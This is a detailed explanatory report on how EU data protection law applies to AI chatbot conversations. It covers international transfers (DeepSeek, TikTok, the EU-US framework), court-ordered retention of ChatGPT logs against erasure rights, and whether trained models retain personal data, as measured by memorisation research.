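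The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) applied the GDPR's transfer rules and found that DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that China protected German users' data as well as the EU does. Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and users have no enforceable rights or effective remedies there. On 6 May the commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its apps from Germany. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

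That report was a notice, so Apple and Google had to review it promptly but could decide whether to remove the app. The commissioner probably had few better options, since a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office in Europe. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed how the two companies responded, whether the Garante has finished its investigation, and whether DeepSeek has destroyed the Korean prompts.

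### What Chapter V requires

Chapter V of the GDPR is meant to keep data protected after they leave the European Economic Area (EEA). It does not define a transfer. In guidelines completed in 2023, the EDPB set three conditions:

- The sender, called the exporter, is a controller or processor to which the GDPR applies for the processing in question.
- The exporter sends the data to another controller or processor, called the importer, or lets it see them.
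- The importer is in a country outside the EEA, even if the GDPR also applies to it directly.

If all three conditions are met, the exporter first checks whether the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the destination. An adequacy decision is a finding that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Data can go to such a country without further safeguards, although the transfer still needs a legal basis, like any other use of the data. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have adequacy decisions, but China does not.

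Without an adequacy decision, most companies use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has written and the exporter and importer sign. The importer promises to protect the data, tell the exporter about government demands for them, and challenge demands that look unlawful. People like Anna can enforce many of these promises, although they did not sign the contract.

But a contract cannot bind the importer's government. The EU's Court of Justice therefore held in its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment that the exporter must check whether the destination country's law and practice would prevent the importer from honouring the contract. If they would, the exporter must either fix the problem with additional measures or stop the transfer.

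Encryption is the usual extra measure. A hospital can keep an encrypted backup in a country with intrusive surveillance if the key stays in Europe. Encryption does not work for Anna's question about her joints, because the chatbot needs readable text to answer it and a reviewer needs readable text to rate the answer. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB found no effective technical measure for recipients who need readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. The assessment of the destination's law therefore matters more for chats than for backups.

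Article 49 contains narrow exceptions for transfers that have neither an adequacy decision nor safeguards. One allows a transfer if the person explicitly consents after the company has explained the risks. Anna would have to read something like "Chinese authorities may obtain this conversation, and you may have no effective way to challenge them" and expressly agree. The EDPB regards such consent as suitable for particular transfers, so it is a poor basis for sending every message millions of people type. Anna's consent also would not cover her sister Marie. Another exception allows transfers necessary for a contract with the person, but it is meant for occasional transfers.

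### When a user writes directly to a foreign company

If Anna types her question into DeepSeek's website, she is sending her own data, and she is neither a controller nor a processor. The EDPB gives the example of a woman in Italy who orders a dress from an online shop in Singapore. Her order is not a transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR, although the shop has to comply with the GDPR if it targets customers in the EU.

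The Berlin finding seems to hold even though DeepSeek also collects its users' data directly, because DeepSeek then passes the data to Chinese processors, as the Berlin commissioner noted. On the EDPB's view, that second step is a transfer even though both companies are in China, since the GDPR applies to DeepSeek and the processor is a separate importer outside the EEA. The Garante avoided the issue by relying on the security rule, which would also cover a company that stored every chat on its own servers and shared them with nobody.

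The rest of the GDPR applies whether or not there is a transfer. A foreign chatbot company needs a legal basis and a representative in the EU, and it must inform users clearly and respect their rights. Under Article 32 it must also consider the risk that its own government will read the chats. The EDPB accepts that a company may have to conclude that it cannot lawfully process the data in its home country.

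The answer changes if a nurse in Ghent pastes a patient's record into DeepSeek for work. Her hospital is a controller, so it is exporting the patient's data to China and must comply with Chapter V.

It may also change if the chatbot company has a European subsidiary. In August 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without a valid transfer tool. Uber argued that the drivers had sent the data to its American servers through the app. The regulator rejected this argument because Uber's Dutch company and its American parent jointly decided how to use the data. By that reasoning, a provider whose Irish company is responsible for European users cannot avoid Chapter V by routing those users' messages directly to California.

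Oddly, a company that opens a European office takes on transfer duties that a company without one may avoid, even though regulators can reach the company with an office much more easily.

### What TikTok's assessment of Chinese law cost

TikTok received the largest penalty so far for transfers to China. The case concerned videos and user profiles, but chatbot companies face the same rules. TikTok stored European users' data outside China but let engineers in China access it remotely. It had signed standard contractual clauses and assessed Chinese law. In April 2025 Ireland's DPC decided that the assessment was inadequate. TikTok had identified Chinese laws on terrorism and espionage that differed materially from EU standards, but had not shown that its safeguards made up for the differences.

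The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to inform users properly about them. TikTok had 159 million monthly users in Europe, according to the High Court judge Mulcahy (2025), in *[2025] IEHC 619*, so the fines came to about €3.30 per user. The DPC also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months. That order could have cost TikTok far more than the fines, as the company put its losses at $3 billion, according to a headline from The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026).

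On 3 June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The court held that a company must be able to demonstrate, with an adequate assessment, that the data are well protected. It rejected TikTok's argument that a company complies if it satisfies itself that they are. The regulator need only find a gap in the company's assessment and does not have to study Chinese law independently.

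This puts the burden on the company that wants to send the data, which is reasonable, since it chose the destination and knows who will have access. It also means that a chatbot provider with weak paperwork could lose a case even if nobody proves that a foreign agency read any chats.

The court also held that a company must name the countries it sends data to. A chatbot provider that tells Anna only that it uses "service providers around the world" would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

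The DPC lost part of the case because it had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had not explained why the protections in Project Clover, TikTok's programme for securing European data, did not justify a different remedy. The court cancelled the corrective orders and sent them back to the DPC, which was reconsidering the transfer ban at the end of June, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

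The fine is not final either. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* explains that the June judgment upheld the DPC's power to fine but left the amount for later. This differs from Stanciuc (2026), *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, which reported that the court had left the €530 million standing. On 29 July the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. Such references usually take more than a year.

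TikTok could meanwhile continue the transfers because the High Court had paused the ban in November 2025. The court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and TikTok's losses nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, RTÉ reported. TikTok could therefore still lawfully give staff in China access to European data while the case continued, nearly five years after the DPC opened its inquiry in September 2021. A chatbot company could train several generations of models in that time.

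### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

Most popular chatbots send Europeans' chats to the United States. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements for such transfers, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data and Europeans had no effective remedy.

The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, is an adequacy decision from July 2023 that covers only American companies that join. Each year, these companies must promise the US Department of Commerce that they will follow a set of privacy principles, and American regulators can act against them if they break that promise. An executive order limits US intelligence agencies to collection that is necessary and proportionate. It also created the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the executive branch that reviews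 Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court rejected the challenge on 3 September 2025. It held that the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges sufficiently protected their independence. It also held that bulk collection did not need prior approval if a court could review it afterwards, which the review court could do.

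The General Court judged the framework as it stood in July 2023, so later changes could not affect the outcome. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees privacy in American intelligence work, which left it without a quorum. The Commission must monitor such changes and can suspend the framework. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. It is unconfirmed whether that court has ruled.

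Google, Microsoft and Meta have joined the framework. OpenAI's and Anthropic's European privacy policies in 2025 instead cited standard contractual clauses for transfers not covered by an adequacy decision. Mistral, as a French company, needs a transfer tool only when it sends chats to recipients outside the EEA.

Clauses would give a company only limited protection if the framework were struck down. The EDPB allows companies that use clauses to rely on the Commission's favourable view of American surveillance law, because the executive order protects European data however they are transferred. If the Court of Justice rejected that view, OpenAI's clauses would remain valid as a contract, but the company would need another basis for its assessment of American law, and Google would need both a contract and an assessment.

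### From Ghent to California and Nairobi

Suppose Anna uses a chatbot from an American company whose Irish subsidiary is responsible for European users. The American company trains the models and sends some chats to a labelling firm in Nairobi, Kenya, which has no adequacy decision.

| Step | Is it a transfer? | What the companies need |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sends her question to the Irish company | No | A legal basis and the other ordinary GDPR duties |
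| The Irish company gives the American parent access | Yes | The parent's membership of the framework, or standard clauses and an assessment of American law |
| The parent sends the chat to Nairobi | Yes, an onward transfer | A contract that keeps up the same protection, and an assessment of Kenyan law if the parent relies on the clauses |
| The Nairobi firm passes it to a subcontractor elsewhere | Yes, another onward transfer | The client's permission, matching contract terms and a check of that country's law |

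The rules for the third step depend on the second. If the parent signed standard clauses, it can generally bring in the Nairobi firm only if that firm accepts the same clauses or another valid safeguard applies. If the parent joined the framework, it needs a contract that limits the firm to using the data for specified purposes and requires the same level of protection. The framework is less explicit than the clauses about assessing Kenyan law. In 2023 the EDPB asked the Commission to clarify that these contracts must also work in practice under the destination country's law.

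None of these tools makes the training lawful by itself. The provider still needs an Article 9 exception for the health data, and it has to tell Anna that her chat may go to Kenya.

Removing Anna's account details before the chat leaves California would reduce the risk, but the Nairobi firm would probably still be handling personal data. Each extra company also makes her rights harder to honor. If she asks for erasure, the provider has to pass the request down the chain, which it can do only if it has recorded which chats it sent where.

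### Whether storing chats in Europe solves the problem

The TikTok case shows why storing data in Europe is not enough, although many providers offer this to business customers and TikTok has spent heavily on European data centres. When an engineer in Beijing opens a file stored in Dublin, its contents reach Beijing, where Chinese authorities can put pressure on the engineer. For the same reason, a provider that stores Anna's chat in Frankfurt but lets its American parent train on it still needs a transfer tool.

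A company's statements about where it stores data can also turn out to be wrong. TikTok told the DPC in April 2025 that some European data had been stored on servers in China, contrary to what it had said during the inquiry. The DPC opened a second inquiry that July.

The EDPB treats remote access as a transfer only when another controller or processor receives the data. If an employee of the Irish company reads a chat on a business trip to India, the data stays within the company, so Chapter V does not apply. The company still has to assess the security risk and might have to forbid the access. If a labelling contractor in India opened the same chat, the company would need a safeguard, because the contractor would be a separate recipient.

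A provider could go further and keep storage, training and human review in Europe. Chapter V would then mostly not apply to the chats. If the provider has an American parent, a US court could still order the parent to produce data held by its European subsidiary. The EDPB does not regard that possibility alone as a transfer, but a hospital choosing a chatbot supplier should take it into account. The provider might also want to send the finished model to the United States, which would raise the question of whether the model contains personal data.

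DeepSeek also publishes many of its models for anyone to download. A company in Ghent can run one on its own server, so Anna's chat need not leave the building. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about both Chinese tools and open-source software that relies on Chinese AI. Such software may carry other risks, but for Chapter V the company has to check where the software sends the chats and who can read them, not where the model was trained.

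## Deleting stored chats: the court order that stopped OpenAI from erasing logs

American courts can affect what happens to a European's chat once it is on an American company's servers. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. The order conflicts with the right to erasure in Article 17 GDPR. The lawsuit also revealed much about where copies of chats remain.

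The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later sued as well. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles for users. Logs of ChatGPT's conversations are evidence for the second claim.

### The order of 13 May 2025

In January 2025 the court refused the newspapers' request that OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. In May the magistrate judge found in *Order* (Wang, 2025) that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so. She ordered it to set aside and keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

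In a second *Order* three days later, Wang (2025) explained her concern that someone might use ChatGPT to get round The Times's paywall, then hear about the lawsuit and delete the chats. The remaining logs would then understate the copying.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the newspapers had no evidence that users behaved this way. It already kept tens of billions of conversations that the newspapers could sample, and it argued that they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the extra data was irrelevant to their claims. The remaining 0.006% could still be a large number of chats, since 0.006% of 10 billion deleted chats would be 600,000. But the court made OpenAI keep everything before anyone had tested whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

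On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their chats.

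### How the order treated European users

The order originally made no exception for Europe. If Anna had deleted her chat about her joints on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep it into the autumn, when normally it would have erased it by 1 July.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), dated 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to set aside new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from requests "originating from within" the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

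That wording refers to where the user was during the chat, not where she lives. If Anna had asked ChatGPT about her rash while on holiday in Boston that July and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to go on keeping it. The agreement also requires OpenAI to preserve logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites, mostly news sites, wherever the users are. At least two of the sites have Spanish addresses.

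The October order allowed OpenAI to delete the other European chats but set no date. It is unclear when OpenAI erased them or whether any European regulator examined why it had kept them.

### The 20 million conversations

The newspapers' lawyers received a different set of chats, which OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, then refused to hand over all 20 million. Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (MLex, 2026) quotes the ruling.

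Stein also held that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. This argument does not apply to Anna's sister Marie, who disclosed nothing to OpenAI.

The sample was a small share of OpenAI's stored conversations, but a regular user had a fair chance of being in it. Suppose OpenAI held 40 billion conversations and drew 20 million at random. Each chat then had a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, and a user with 500 chats in those two years had about a 22% chance of having at least one selected. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI excluded Europeans from the draw.

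OpenAI removed identifying details before handing over the chats. Its first version, delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Removing too much from a chat makes it useless as evidence and as training material.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". The newspapers say in their court papers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that OpenAI had gathered 78 million of these chats and removed identifying details from them by June 2023, for an internal project on the reproduction of copyrighted text. If so, a copy made for one project survived for nearly three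 years. A user who deleted the original chat in 2024 would probably not have known that this copy existed.

On 9 July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting billions of chats after the lawsuit began, and for continuing to delete some after the May 2025 order. They say that over a million of the conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI handed it over, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the court has decided the motion.

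If the missing conversations disappeared because users had deleted them, that would show Anna that the delete button works even on chats from years earlier, as OpenAI promises.

### What Article 17 requires

Under Article 17 GDPR, a person can have her data erased if any one of six grounds applies:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
- She withdraws her consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
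- She objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company has processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- The company collected the data when offering an online service directly to a child.

The fourth ground could help Anna and Marie most. If a company trains on health data without an Article 9 exception, as the Belgian authority found in its chatbot case, both sisters can demand that it erase the data it used for training. Unlike an objection, this ground doesn't require either of them to explain her particular situation.

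The company must act without undue delay and tell the person what it has done within one month. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. The GDPR prescribes no form for a request, so pressing "delete" arguably counts as one, at least for that chat. Under Article 19, the company must also report the erasure to everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Anna asks who they are, it must tell her.

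The principle of storage limitation in Article 5 requires a company to delete or anonymise data once it no longer needs them, even if nobody asks it to. It has to set a retention period for each purpose. ChatGPT keeps a user's history until she deletes it, which makes sense while she still returns to her old chats but is hard to justify for an account she abandoned years ago.

Storage limits also reduce what a court can demand. The newspapers could obtain chats from 2022 because OpenAI still had them. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data to begin with.

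### The exception for legal claims

A company may refuse to erase data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Article 17 does not limit this exception to claims in European courts, and Article 9 has a matching exception for health data. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had to keep Anna's deleted chat to defend itself in New York.

But OpenAI told the American court that keeping the deleted chats would serve no useful purpose, which makes it awkward to tell a European regulator that they were necessary. OpenAI's best answer is that disobeying the order could have brought penalties that damaged its defence, whatever the chats contained. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the chats while it challenged the order, but a weaker one for keeping them the whole time. In October the newspapers agreed to release most of the European chats from the order, which suggests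 that the newspapers could have done without those chats from the start.

### Why a foreign order is not a legal basis

In a June 2025 statement, OpenAI answered the question of whether the order violates the GDPR by saying that it was complying "because we must follow the law". But a legal obligation counts as a legal basis under Article 6 GDPR only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an order from New York does not qualify. The exception in Article 17 for data that a company is legally obliged to keep has the same limit.

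Under Article 48, authorities and courts in the EU may recognise or enforce a foreign order to transfer or disclose personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company may still rely on the other grounds for transfers in Chapter V. In guidelines completed in June 2025, the EDPB explained that a company in the EU that receives such an order therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and a valid ground for the transfer.

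Read literally, Article 48 fits the order to produce 20 million conversations better than the order to keep deleted ones, because keeping data is neither a transfer nor a disclosure. OpenAI would still need a legal basis for keeping the deleted conversations, most plausibly its legitimate interest in defending itself and avoiding penalties. It would have to weigh that interest against Anna's, and her express request for deletion would count heavily in her favor.

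In a 1987 case about a French aircraft manufacturer, *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*, the US Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, although they should take the other country's interests into account. A company can therefore face penalties in both the United States and Europe.

### Restricting data instead of deleting them

A company in this position can restrict the data under Article 18. It may then store the data but may use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important public interests of the EU or a member state.

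Anna can invoke her right to restriction, for example while a company considers her objection. The company cannot use restriction to override her request for erasure. To refuse erasure, it first needs an exception such as the one for legal claims, and restriction then helps confine the data to that use.

The company would move Anna's chat to a separate system, let only a few lawyers and security staff open it, record each access, and keep it out of training and human review. Within a month it would tell her that it had refused to erase the chat, explain why, and inform her that she could complain to a regulator or go to court. It would check regularly whether the court order still applied, and erase the chat when the order ended.

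OpenAI described much of this on its website. It said that it stored the data separately and that only a "small, audited" legal and security team could access it, solely to meet legal obligations. But this was a poor substitute for telling each person who had deleted a chat. Anna would have seen the chat disappear from her history and assumed it was gone.

### Where Anna's chat survives

Even without a court order, deleting a chat starts a process that can take years to reach every copy. The published periods differ widely.

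| Copy | How long the provider may keep it after deletion | Can the provider find Anna's chat? |
|---|---|---|
| Live database | Up to 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, through her account |
| Backups | Up to six months under Google's general policy | Usually, after restoring the backup |
| Safety logs | OpenAI's statement gives no limit for data it needs for security | Usually, if the log includes her account |
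| De-identified training set | Up to five years at Anthropic, and up to three at Google for chats that people reviewed | Possibly not |
| Labelling firm's files | OpenAI's statement gives no separate deadline | Only if the provider recorded which chats it sent |

A lawyer for OpenAI told the court that the 30-day period exists so that the company "can go back", even for data it has marked for deletion. This is useful if Anna deletes the wrong chat or a fault deletes thousands of chats.

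Backups are harder to edit because companies usually store them as large, compressed blocks. A provider can keep a list of deleted chats' IDs and delete those chats again whenever it restores a backup. It should also overwrite each backup on a fixed schedule so that the remaining copies of deleted chats eventually disappear.

A provider may be able to justify keeping safety logs for longer because they serve a separate purpose, such as catching someone who opens new accounts after a ban. That does not justify keeping every chat, since a log of Anna's medical question has little safety value if no filter flagged it.

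Labelling firms need clear instructions because Anna's request may arrive mid-project, before their contracts require them to delete anything. The provider would have to send the firm the chat's code number, and the firm would have to delete the text, any rewritten reply that repeats her details, and its own backups.

### Finding a chat without a name on it

A provider that has separated training copies from accounts may answer Anna's request by saying it no longer knows which copy is hers. Article 11 GDPR allows this if the provider can show that it cannot identify her. But if she provides enough additional information to identify her, her right to erasure applies again. She could give the date and quote her message, since few people will have written the same sentences about their joints and a sister with lupus.

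That works only if the company can search its data for text, and whether it can is one of the main disputes in the New York case. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer said the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The News Plaintiffs say the same engineer's later testimony showed that OpenAI had already built and used tools for this. If they are right, OpenAI could probably find a distinctive chat in a de-identified dataset too.

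The company would then have to check that Anna wrote the message, since anyone who had seen it could quote it. If she has already deleted the original, she may have no proof left. She would do better to save a copy and send her request before deleting the original.

A provider could avoid this problem by giving each training copy a random code and keeping a separate, tightly restricted list that links the codes to the original chats. When Anna deletes a chat, software looks up the code, erases the training copy and then removes the entry from the list. The list could also let someone link a training copy to her account, but that risk seems worth taking for free text, which often contains enough detail to identify a person anyway.

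Marie has a harder task because she has no account, does not know the date and cannot quote a message she has never seen. If the provider's filter has removed her name, searching for "Marie Claes" will find nothing, although the training copy may still describe a sister diagnosed with lupus at 31.

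## Whether a trained model still holds personal data from chats

Even if a provider deletes every stored copy of Anna's chat, it may already have trained a model on the chat. Her right to erasure applies to that model only if the model itself contains personal data. European regulators have disagreed since 2024 about whether models do, and the answer depends partly on how the provider used the chat in training.

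### Hamburg's argument from tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published in July 2024 by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), argues that a language model stores no personal data. Its argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text before a model processes it. The sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller" and so on. Training teaches the model that "ller" often follows "Mü" in some contexts, while "he" follows it in others to make "Mühe" (effort), but the model has no entry for Mia Müller.

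HmbBfDI contrasts tokens and the statistical links between them with items that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those items points to or describes a particular person, which in HmbBfDI's view tokens and their links do not. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

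If Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) is right, storing a model is not processing personal data. A person could demand access to or erasure of personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but would have no such rights over the model itself. A company would still need a legal basis for training, but breaking data protection law during training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

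The token argument would also imply that a text file of Anna's chat holds no personal data, since the file contains only numbers that stand for letters, and no single number is about Anna. The information is in the order of the numbers, and a model that can complete a sentence about Mia Müller has kept that order. In response to a related comparison with encryption, HmbBfDI says that a key restores an encrypted text in full, whereas nothing restores a whole training set from a model. That is true, but one recoverable sentence would be enough to harm Marie.

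HmbBfDI argues more convincingly from the effort needed to identify someone. It accepts that people have occasionally extracted training text from fine-tuned models (models given further training on a smaller dataset). But under the court's case law, illegal or disproportionately laborious means of identifying someone do not count when deciding whether data is personal. Attacks on models take expertise and time, they may be a crime in Germany, and attackers need the original training data to check whether the output is real. Researchers put the cost of one attack at $200, but HmbBfDI objects that this covered only the queries.

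That reasoning is more convincing for strangers than for people who know the family. Marie's neighbour could tell who a sentence about Marie Claes and lupus refers to without seeing the training data. The provider has the training data and may lawfully test its own model. Chats also usually enter a model through fine-tuning, and HmbBfDI acknowledges that reproduction of training data happens with fine-tuning.

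### The EDPB's test

Five months later, the European regulators took a different view. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), they declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. They reasoned that such data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

A model is anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The test applies to "any data subject", so a low average likelihood across everyone in the training data is not enough. For example, if a provider trains on chats from 10 million people and a determined user could extract recognisable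 details about one in 100,000 of them, the model is not anonymous, because 100 people could be affected.

The company has to supply the evidence. The EDPB tells regulators to examine:

- how the company chose its sources, and whether it filtered or pseudonymised the data before training;
- whether its training methods limit overfitting or use a privacy technique such as differential privacy, which adds calculated randomness to hide any one record's influence;
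- what it has done to keep personal data out of the model's answers, which may not stop someone with direct access to the weights;
- audits of whether engineers built the model as planned;
- who tested the model against known attacks, when, how and with what results;
- records such as risk assessments and the ratio of training data to parameters.

None of these is conclusive, and passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. The amount of testing needed also depends on who can access the model. A reward model that only a provider's employees can use may need less testing than a model anyone can download. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

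EDPB Opinion 28/2024 leaves regulators a lot of discretion. It uses "case by case" 16 times and "may" or "might" 161 times, according to the IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. But national regulators must take "utmost account" of the opinion in individual cases, and a dispute can end in a binding decision, according to Jambert and De Cicco's *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (2025).

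Companies also have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. Under the opinion, the GDPR does not apply to running a demonstrably anonymous model, even if the company trained it unlawfully.

### How regulators and courts have taken sides

Most later regulators have followed the EDPB. In guidance of July 2025, France's CNIL tells developers to test whether people can extract personal data from their models. The same month, Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation based on the premise that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. The industry association Bitkom (2025) replied that models are not databases and are trained to learn patterns. D64 (2025), a civil society group, argued instead that models must count as processing personal data if their providers cannot prove that nobody is identifiable.

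Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), two of the federal commissioner's staff, presented the results in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* and advised assuming, when in doubt, that personal data remain in the training data. This advice does not settle whether the trained model also holds personal data. The DSK, the conference of German regulators to which Hamburg also belongs, has gone further by listing the operation of models with memorised data among the matters that legislators could regulate. Such rules would have little purpose if models never held personal data.

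Reactions outside the EU were also divided. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was dismayed by Hamburg's paper. Her bill, which became law in September 2024, recognises that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that a model contains only the few personal data it has memorised, and that extracting them takes the right prompt. On this view, those data are personal in a given application only if someone is reasonably likely to write that prompt there. Similarly, the comments in *EDPS v SRB* could be personal data for one organisation and not for another. A stranger is unlikely to type Anna's exact sentences, but another patient with aching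 joints and a rash might type something close.

It is unconfirmed whether any European court has decided this question under the GDPR. Two copyright rulings from November 2025 addressed a similar one. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. A week later, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics because simple prompts made the models output them. Neither ruling decides Anna's case, because the test in copyright law is whether a model contains a copy of a work, while the test under the GDPR is whether someone can learn something about a person.

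### How researchers measure memorisation

One common test is extraction from a prefix, in which researchers give a model the beginning of a training text and check whether it writes the rest. Suppose Anna wrote "my sister Marie Claes was diagnosed with lupus at 31", and the model continues "my sister" with "Marie Claas was diagnosed with lupus at 32". Two of the 42 characters are wrong, so the normalised edit distance, which is the number of edits divided by the length, is about 0.05. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, count anything up to 0.1 as memorised, provided that a control model trained without the text does not also produce it. The control is needed because a model trained on medical texts might mention lupus to anyone who describes its symptoms.

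Edit distance misses paraphrases. "Marie got her lupus diagnosis in her early thirties" would not count as a match, although it tells the neighbour nearly as much as the original wording.

In the other main test, membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. The attacker typically compares the text's probability under the model with its probability under a reference model that was not trained on it. Researchers report the result as an AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training text above a random other text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A successful attack reveals no new text, but it could reveal that Anna had used a chatbot for lupus patients. HmbBfDI gives such attacks little weight because they show that a company used a text, not that the model stores it. The EDPB includes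 them among the tests it expects.

Membership inference often fails on pretraining data because the datasets are vast and the model is trained on each example only a few times. It works much better on fine-tuned models, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), because companies fine-tune on smaller datasets, often in repeated passes. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues trained a classifier to detect traces of fine-tuning in transformers, the usual type of language model. It reached an AUC of 0.908 on transformers that were not used to train it, and scored higher in three tests on other types of model.

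Repetition increases the risk because each pass makes the same words a little more probable. Removing near-duplicates, as Meta does to save effort, therefore also helps privacy. Unusual text is at risk because a model can lower its training loss on it only by learning those specific words. Thousands of other recipes help a model predict most of a soup recipe, but nothing else in the data helps it predict that Marie Claes was diagnosed at 31. A single pass may not be enough for the model to learn this, but a chat kept for five years could be used in several rounds of training.

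### Imitation, reward models and direct preference learning

An early study by Pappu and colleagues at Google traced memorisation through each stage of preference training. They studied code completion, mainly using Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The results are therefore mostly of historical interest for today's chatbots, but the study's design separates the stages clearly.

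Researchers generated 6,554 small Python programs. To imitate personal data, they planted file paths containing invented people's names in 1,489 of them, such as a folder belonging to "MeganCollins". They then trained models on the programs in different ways and gave each model the start of a program to complete.

| How the programs entered training | Ordinary programs memorised | Invented file paths reproduced |
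|---|---|---|
| The model imitated them | 17.6% | 50% |
| They trained a reward model, which then scored the model's output | 0.9% | 0% |
| The model learned directly from the preferences | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |

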